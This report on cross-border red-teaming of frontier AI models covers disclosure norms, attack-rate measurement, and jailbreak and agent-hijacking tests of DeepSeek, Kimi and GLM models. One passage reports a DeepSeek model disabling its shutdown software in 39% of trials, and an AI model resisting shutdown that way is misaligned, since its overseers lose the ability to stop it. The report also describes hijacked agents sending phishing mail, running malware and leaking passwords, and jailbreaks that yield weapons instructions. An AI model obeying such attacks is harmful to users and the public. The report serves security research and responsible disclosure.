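# Cross-border red-teaming of frontier AI models and the norms that govern it

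## What cross-border red-teaming is and where its disclosure rules come from

Cross-border red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model by people or organizations based in a different country from its developer. It happens mostly among the United States, China and the United Kingdom. American researchers and officials attack Chinese models to see where their safeguards fail, Chinese teams do the same to American models, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests American models by agreement with their developers. Most of the targets are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

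Anyone who finds a weakness this way has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. In software security, it took decades to reach the now fairly settled practice of telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. People who test AI have largely borrowed this practice. How well it fits depends on the kind of flaw and on whether the developer still controls the model.

### Jailbreaks, hijacks and the attack success rate

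*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses "red-teaming" to mean testing whether someone can induce a language model to produce harmful output. The usual tool is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful requests. How wide the range must be is a matter of convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of four American companies' models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. By that standard, its testers found many in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A finding of none covers only the attacks that the testers tried. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*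 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Agent hijacking has a different victim, the user of an AI agent. An AI agent is a model that acts for a user by reading mail, browsing websites and running code. The attacker hides malicious instructions in the data the agent processes, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reported on a public hijacking competition in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once.

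Testers summarize such work with an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with under attack. A good part of this rate reflects the test rather than the model. Suppose a test set holds 100 requests, of which 80 ask for something harmful and 20 only sound harmful. The model always answers the 20 harmless requests, and it has a 5% chance of complying with each harmful one on each try.

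| What the testers do | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 80 harmful requests, one try each, with a perfect judge | 0.05 | 5% |
| Use all 100 requests, one try each | (20 + 80 × 0.05) / 100 | 24% |
| Use the 80, ten tries each, and count any success | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
| Use the 80, one try each, with a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 | 14% |
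| Use the 80, ten tries each, with that same judge | 1 − 0.86¹⁰ | 78% |

The model is the same in all five rows. (The last one assumes that the judge's mistakes on one try are independent of its mistakes on the next.)

All three distortions appear in published research. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Of the ten filed under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline and two harmless. They also analyzed a study that had reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries per request, with the most promising answer selected for judging, while the older one had a single try. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98%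 of the time.

How much repetition matters depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If the invented model's 5% came from four requests that always worked and 76 that never did, ten tries would leave the rate at 5%. Real models fall between that case and one where every request has the same chance of working. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If every attack had had the same 57% chance, 25 independent attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%, so some attacks must almost never have worked.

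Judges are the subtlest problem, because using the same judge for two models does not remove it. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because it errs in different directions on the two systems, it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges over identical answers from two of Meta's Llama models, and the reported rates ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge made the older model look weaker and another the newer one, while a human annotator saw little difference between them. Wan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people in different languages and cultures judge the same content differently, which is a concern when comparing an American model with a Chinese one. A gap of a few points between two countries' models means little until the testers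 have published the requests, the number of tries and the judge, and checked how often the judge errs on each model.

### Three ways to test a foreign model

The simplest method is to test a foreign chatbot as an ordinary customer. A researcher opens an account, or pays for programmatic access, and sends requests without the company's agreement to the test. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call this third-party evaluation, to distinguish it from first-party testing in-house and second-party testing under contract. They warn that companies' terms of service can deter it, since a broad reading of a ban on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection would cover much ordinary research. They propose a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. The developer of a closed model, which outsiders can reach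 only through a service, can also watch the test, shut the account, or change the model partway through. The results therefore apply only to that service during the period of the test.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where the developer can neither see nor stop the testing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Because the downloaded copy never changes, another team can repeat the experiment exactly. But the weights are only part of what the developer's own customers use. Filters outside the model screen requests and answers, and whoever holds the weights can switch them off. Attacks that often succeed on the bare weights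 may therefore rarely succeed on the developer's app. Press coverage of "the model" can easily confuse the two.

The remaining route is an agreement with the developer, which supplies access, sometimes before release, and usually keeps some say over what is published. The hijacking competition was partly of this kind. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* that Gray Swan, the company that hosted it, designed it with UK AISI, CAISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An agreement to provide access does not settle how the developer will respond to findings. Gleave's organisation, the non-profit FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee action on any given report.

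### How software security learned to disclose

The borrowed rules go back to 1988, when the United States set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) after what the handbook *Gray Hat Hacking*, in *CERT's Current Process*, calls the first major virus outbreak on the internet. CERT/CC is a federally funded part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It takes reports from people who find flaws and passes them to the companies that can fix them.

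At its simplest, coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) describes a loop in which someone who finds a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and who else should hear of it, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". In practice there are four stages: private notice to the vendor, an embargo during which all sides keep the flaw secret, a fix, and publication.

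Without an end date, the embargo turns into suppression. CERT/CC (2000) announced in October of that year that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. The practice was controversial. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter limit would not speed up repairs, but with no limit, finders who feel ignored publish on their own to pressure the vendor, often with a working attack attached. CERT/CC may publish sooner if a flaw is being actively exploited, or later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard. Vendors may post their own statements even when they disagree with CERT/CC's assessment.

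Before publication, CERT/CC may share a report with outside experts, operators of critical national infrastructure and its sponsors, which include the US government's cybersecurity agency. This is unremarkable for an American vendor, but a Chinese developer might reasonably see CERT/CC as a body that can show the developer's unpatched flaws to a rival government. National laws on flaw reports in China and the United States further complicate the go-between's role.

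### Where "report, patch, publish" breaks

The software model of reporting assumes that each flaw has a vendor who owns it. This assumption caused difficulty when CERT/CC issued a notice about a weakness shared by every classifier trained with one very common algorithm. In its guide, CERT/CC asks whether it should have told the algorithm's inventors, who had deployed nothing, or the developers of every product that relied on it, whom nobody could list. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, because one that works on a company's model often works on its competitors' models too. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that companies do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each affected developer separately.

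CERT/CC applied the classic procedure to this problem in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Two people had reported two jailbreaks. One worked on eight services, made by six American companies plus DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, and the other worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first group had 50 days and X had 17. According to the notice, various vendors had supplied statements and altered their services, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek thanked the reporter, classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by a jailbreak that the same notice lists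 as working on its service. The disagreement seems to be about terminology. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues define a flaw as anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the system's safety or security, and a jailbreak fits that definition whether or not a security engineer would call it a vulnerability.

Publishing an attack on an AI model is also riskier than publishing an ordinary software vulnerability, because attacks can transfer between models. In the competition data that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A tester who waits for the best-defended company to respond before publishing an attack may therefore still put other companies' models at risk.

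The next step is to patch the flaw. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is difficult for hijacking attacks. SQL injection is an old attack in which a website's database treats a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent it completely because databases can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

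Whether the same goes for jailbreaks is in dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. They answer that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some defences block a whole class from a few examples. Both sides can be right, since a developer can block a known attack fairly quickly but preventing the next one is harder. The strongest existing hijacking attack worked on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, but CAISI and UK AISI staff reached 81% by building new attacks for that model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on safeguards, found that success rates have been falling but that sophisticated attackers still get through about half the time when they have ten attempts. An embargo on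 a jailbreak therefore has no natural end, and the parties have to agree on either how low the success rate must fall or a date.

The last assumption, that a fix reaches the people who need it, fails for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can correct its own hosted service and its next release, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also undo its protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning (further training) on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open models resist misuse.

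Delaying disclosure after an open model's release still helps somewhat, because companies that host the model for others can add filters and the developer can prepare its successor. But it helps much less than it does with a closed model, and it leaves people who run their own copies uninformed. A warning is more useful before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that developers must set safety margins differently for open models, because most protections at the point of use disappear once the weights are released.

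### Four questions for every case

1. Did the developer give permission? A company that publishes weights has given up control over who tests them. One that runs a closed service has terms of use, which an uninvited tester may have broken.
2. Whom did the testers tell first? It may have been the developer, a go-between such as CERT/CC, their own government, or the public. Telling one's own government first is the choice most likely to look hostile from across a border.
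3. What did the testers publish? A success rate, a description of the weakness and a working attack carry very different risks. A rate without the requests, the number of tries and the judge is also hard for anyone to check.
4. What did the developer do? It may have replied, changed the service, disputed the finding or stayed silent. Silence is weak evidence of inaction, since a company can alter a closed model without telling anyone. With open weights, a safer next version is often the most that a tester can hope for.

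## American researchers test DeepSeek, 2025–2026

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. Within two weeks, American security companies were examining the model and DeepSeek's servers uninvited. Private and non-profit researchers, including the security company CrowdStrike, have continued this work, as have the US government's testers at CAISI. DeepSeek sells access to its models and also gives away the weights, so it may be able to fix a weakness in its own service but not in copies people have already downloaded.

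### An open database and a failed test

On 29 January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz's researchers listed its contents and said they ran no queries more intrusive than that.

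According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, DeepSeek reportedly had no public relations staff, so Wiz sent the details to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Johann, an independent security researcher, also had trouble reaching the company in late 2024. *DeepSeek AI* describes how Johann found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's account on DeepSeek's website. Johann could find no security contact, so he wrote through the "Contact Us" form, and DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after they had exchanged a few messages.

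Two days after Wiz's announcement, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 itself. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. The program found one for every request, for less than $50 in total. The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and they advised businesses to add third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells. In their post, they don't mention telling DeepSeek beforehand.

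Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot "apparently has big holes in its security safeguards". Cisco's results for other models were more mixed than the headlines suggested. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave attack success rates of 26% for o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Futurism pointed out that the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was 96%. In a test of 50 requests, that means 48 attacks succeeded against Llama, compared with all 50 against R1. A model whose true rate was 96% would fail on all 50 about one time in eight (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13). Cisco's test is good evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 or Claude, but it barely supports the same claim about Llama.

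It is also unclear how much harm a success represented. Cisco counted a request as a success if R1 gave an affirmative answer, whether or not the answer was accurate or useful. HarmBench includes requests to violate copyright as well as ones about cybercrime and chemical weapons.

The two January findings called for different handling. The database's owner could protect everyone whose data was inside by closing it, but no one could fix a jailbreak of R1 in every copy once people had downloaded the weights.

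Some jailbreaks can be fixed, though. SC Media reported that the security company Wallarm had used one to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and that DeepSeek had since fixed the problem. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also reported a patch, made after researchers privately disclosed the problem. DeepSeek could protect the system prompt because it was part of the company's own service.

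### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek later published worse findings about R1 than most outsiders had. In 2025 it described the model in the journal *Nature*, with a safety report in the supplementary material. tech360.tv noted that DeepSeek had run risk evaluations before but had never revealed details in a peer-reviewed article. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes comparison scores that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, so the company finished the safety report after Cisco's test.

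The report distinguishes between the bare model and the model as DeepSeek serves it. On the official service, software checks each user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 Chinese questions in each of 28 categories of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers report that it agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

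| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

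The figure for R1 without its filter broadly supports Cisco's finding, but it somewhat overstates R1's disadvantage because the American companies' figures include whatever filters those companies run. With its own filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct questions, because the filtered service refused 87.3% of the jailbreak attempts outright. Presumably the jailbreak templates contain wording that matches the filter's keyword list.

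DeepSeek's researchers concluded that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally lack a filter. They recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service add one, and they published the review instructions DeepSeek uses in its own filter. The recommendation seems to have been easy to miss, since the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives DeepSeek no credit for recommending safeguards to other developers.

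Alex Colville of the China Media Project complains that DeepSeek buried the jailbreak figure in its technical papers, and he doubts that the filter works as well as reported. His group tried an old and very simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's own website, where the filter was presumably running, and within about five minutes had accurate instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. The same jailbreak worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI had blocked it long before, and terminated the group's accounts after a single attempt. The group's results suggest that the 4.3% figure depends heavily on which jailbreaks DeepSeek put in its test set, but they do not refute it, because a few successful conversations cannot establish a rate.

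### FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On 11 May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on FAR.AI's attempts to break the model's safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but when the researchers used any of three jailbreaks, it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every area.

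The jailbreaks took little skill. The most laborious needed about two and a half hours of work. The quickest needed about 15 minutes because it reused a jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, that had circulated on social media and worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Struppek and colleagues inferred that any updates DeepSeek had made to the model's built-in safeguards had not addressed a weakness that was already public.

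Unlike Cisco, they also tested whether the jailbroken model was still capable. It kept nearly all of its normal performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the attacks yielded competent help as well as compliance.

FAR.AI did not test other models alongside V4 Pro, so its figures cannot show whether DeepSeek was behind its competitors. They do show how little a test of direct requests can reveal, since V4 Pro would have had a perfect score on that test alone. The jump from 0% to 98% is also too large to be explained by the judging errors that affect smaller comparisons.

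FAR.AI ran all of its attacks through DeepSeek's official API, the paid interface for programmers, rather than on a downloaded copy. Either the filter that DeepSeek described in the *Nature* paper for its official services did not cover those requests, or the jailbreaks got past it. Customers who build products on the API would want to know which, because the remedies differ.

### Whom to tell about a model that is both a service and a download

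FAR.AI says that it tells developers about flaws that can be patched and shares "unpatched or unpatchable" ones with the wider community. It is unclear how this rule applies to V4 Pro. DeepSeek could probably have blocked the old public jailbreak quickly on its API, since the text never varied, but not on downloaded copies. The word "unpatched" makes the rule even less clear, because it describes every newly found flaw.

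Struppek and colleagues do not mention warning DeepSeek before they published. Publishing without a warning would be easy to defend for the jailbreak that was already on social media. Attackers had it, and the people who most needed to hear about it were running V4 Pro without a filter. DeepSeek could not have contacted them on FAR.AI's behalf.

The case for publishing without advance notice is weaker for the two jailbreaks that FAR.AI developed itself. FAR.AI reduced the risk by describing them in general terms and leaving out the working text. Still, with a week's notice, DeepSeek and other companies that host the model could have started screening for them on their APIs. The delay would have done little harm to people with their own copies.

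For a model offered in both forms, it would make more sense to warn the developer and the largest hosts, give them a short, fixed deadline, then publish whether or not they have acted. CERT/CC has long handled vulnerabilities in ordinary software in much the same way, but its standard 45 days would be hard to justify when so many users cannot benefit from the wait.

FAR.AI's rule also affects American and Chinese companies differently. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI progress report, describes working with OpenAI on GPT-5 and says the group's findings prompted fixes in that model and in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are closed. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) points out that most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Because the rule depends only on openness, American companies will tend to receive private reports and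 Chinese companies public ones. An American open-weight model would get the same treatment as V4 Pro, but a Chinese developer could understandably see a national bias.

### How DeepSeek has responded

DeepSeek's website now has a "report a vulnerability" button that leads to a security mailbox, according to Stanford CRFM, which found no explanation of what happens to a report, no bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws) and no safe harbour. DeepSeek's terms of use forbid users to attack its models or to probe its software and networks for vulnerabilities without permission. Read literally, these terms would rule out both Wiz's search and FAR.AI's API tests. The licence on R1's weights, by contrast, allows any modification. A cautious researcher would therefore test the downloaded weights rather than the service, although the service is where DeepSeek could act on the results.

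DeepSeek has fixed problems with its servers more reliably than it has answered letters. Its clearest public position on jailbreaks is still its 2025 statement to CERT/CC, which treated them as a familiar nuisance rather than a vulnerability in its systems.

DeepSeek has, however, started paying for outside scrutiny. In November 2026 the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned. They agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro and judged it substantially safer than the April version, which was the one available when FAR.AI ran its test. But under jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers, the August version's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. External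 guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, so the type of risk with the largest drop was still at least about 18 points below its original score.

A Chinese evaluator working for DeepSeek broadly confirmed what FAR.AI, an American non-profit, had found six months earlier in a test DeepSeek had not requested. It is unknown whether that test contributed to the improvements.

Other Chinese researchers have tested DeepSeek without its involvement. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an October study of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, by the Beijing group Fangcun AI, which used the public API and took no money from DeepSeek. The study examined control rather than jailbreaks. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials, but it disabled the software in only 2% when explicitly told to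 allow the shutdown. Fangcun also found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models on several tests. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on that study, and according to Stan it did not answer the *South China Morning Post*'s questions about the one it had paid for.

### A company's record or a country's?

DeepSeek's own table gives good reason not to treat the many tests of this one company as a verdict on Chinese AI. Bare R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak attempts and bare V3 to 36.4%. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so nationality cannot explain the difference. Academic researchers also found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. They noted that R1 had not had extensive safety training and asked whether training a model to reason might weaken its safeguards. If so, the effect is avoidable, because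 o1 is also a reasoning model and had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the American models in the table.

Differences within each country are just as large. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did about as well as GPT-4o against DeepSeek's jailbreaks. In Cisco's test, attack success rates for American models ranged from 26% for o1 to 96% for Llama. In a 2026 comparison by the cloud company Ubicloud, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored almost the same as Claude on standard safety tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100 on the same tests, against 93.6 for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra.

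Studies that cover many developers tend to find the same weaknesses everywhere. In February 2025, just after the Cisco test, FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that fine-tuning could undo the safeguards of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Later that year, Cisco's researchers tested a broader set of models, from four American companies, two Chinese ones and France's Mistral, according to ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), they warned against deploying any open-weight model without layered security controls. An international team then stripped the protections from all 21 open-weight models it tried, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

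The opposing view also has reasonable support. Colville's old jailbreak worked on the models of two Chinese companies but not on OpenAI's, and SecurityWeek reported that R1 was vulnerable to known methods that other developers had already dealt with. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found the pattern FAR.AI had seen in V4 Pro in a newer Moonshot model, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack. That also casts doubt on the earlier Kimi model's good marks in standard tests. Regulation might be a common cause. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Stanford's Graham Webster, who observes that China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Developers who have to satisfy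 those rules may put their effort into the areas the rules emphasize.

The private tests support a narrower conclusion than either reading, which is that DeepSeek's models have been easier to jailbreak than the best-defended closed American ones. DeepSeek's own figures show the same gap. The tests cannot show how much of it comes from the models being Chinese, because they usually compare an open Chinese model with a closed American one. Cisco's January test did include one open model from each country, R1 and Llama 3.1, and their results differed by two requests out of 50.

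## US and UK government tests of Chinese models

American officials tested DeepSeek R1 about as quickly as Cisco did, but they took eight months to publish anything. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that the Commerce Department's testers evaluated R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The department then held the results for months because its leaders were indecisive.

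At the time, the testers worked for the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of them. By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports, the last jointly with UK AISI. Only two include systematic tests of both jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

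| Model | Date | How the testers ran it | Jailbreak tests | Hijacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Presumably downloaded weights | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Weights on CAISI's cloud servers | No | No |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 (completed) | Weights on CAISI's cloud servers | Yes | Yes |
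| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Hosted, before the weights came out | Only whether it refused | No |

### DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore exclude the effect of the filter that DeepSeek puts around its chatbot.

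CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gave different figures, 95 to 100% and 5 to 12% respectively. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

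The 12-fold ratio is hard to use without the underlying rates. It could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a business would take different precautions in each case.

The jailbreak figures are more informative, partly because the American group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, which few of the private tests did. If CAISI's 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Being open-weight would then explain only part of the difference from 94%.

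How far DeepSeek's models trailed American ones depended on the subject. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0 and Opus 4 scored 90.2. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight capability benchmarks whose results CAISI later reprinted. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that GPT-5-mini achieved the same results as V3.1 for 35% less.

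CAISI also tested the models for propaganda. DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next two reports had no jailbreak or hijacking results. In December 2025, CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with the same DeepSeek models and with GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. It referred readers to its DeepSeek report for the method, so it presumably ran downloaded weights again. CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. But K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks and had the highest score of any model on one set of mathematics problems.

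K2 Thinking's political answers varied with the language of the question. They agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points that CAISI raised in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI also found that after a month, the model's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were a tenth of what R1's had been.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method borrowed from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

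1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

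The formula gives each model a single ability score, even if its skills are uneven. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks, but trailed by 16 points on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. The "eight months behind" estimate therefore averages near-parity in some subjects with a longer lag in others.

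DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro matched American models only two months older. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so it is hard to argue that CAISI picked tests DeepSeek would fail. CAISI also published a result that favoured DeepSeek, finding that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close to V4 Pro in both price and ability. In the 2025 report, the American model had been cheaper.

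CAISI gave businesses deciding whether to build on V4 Pro no information about the model's safeguards. FAR.AI's jailbreak test came out ten days later.

### GLM-5.2 holds up better

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI again ran the weights on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in more detail than its previous two reports on Chinese models. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

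CAISI then tried to hijack agents built on GLM-5.2, using 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, it picked the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another, so that a lucky result could not inflate the reported rate. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. That search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, which may be why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust.

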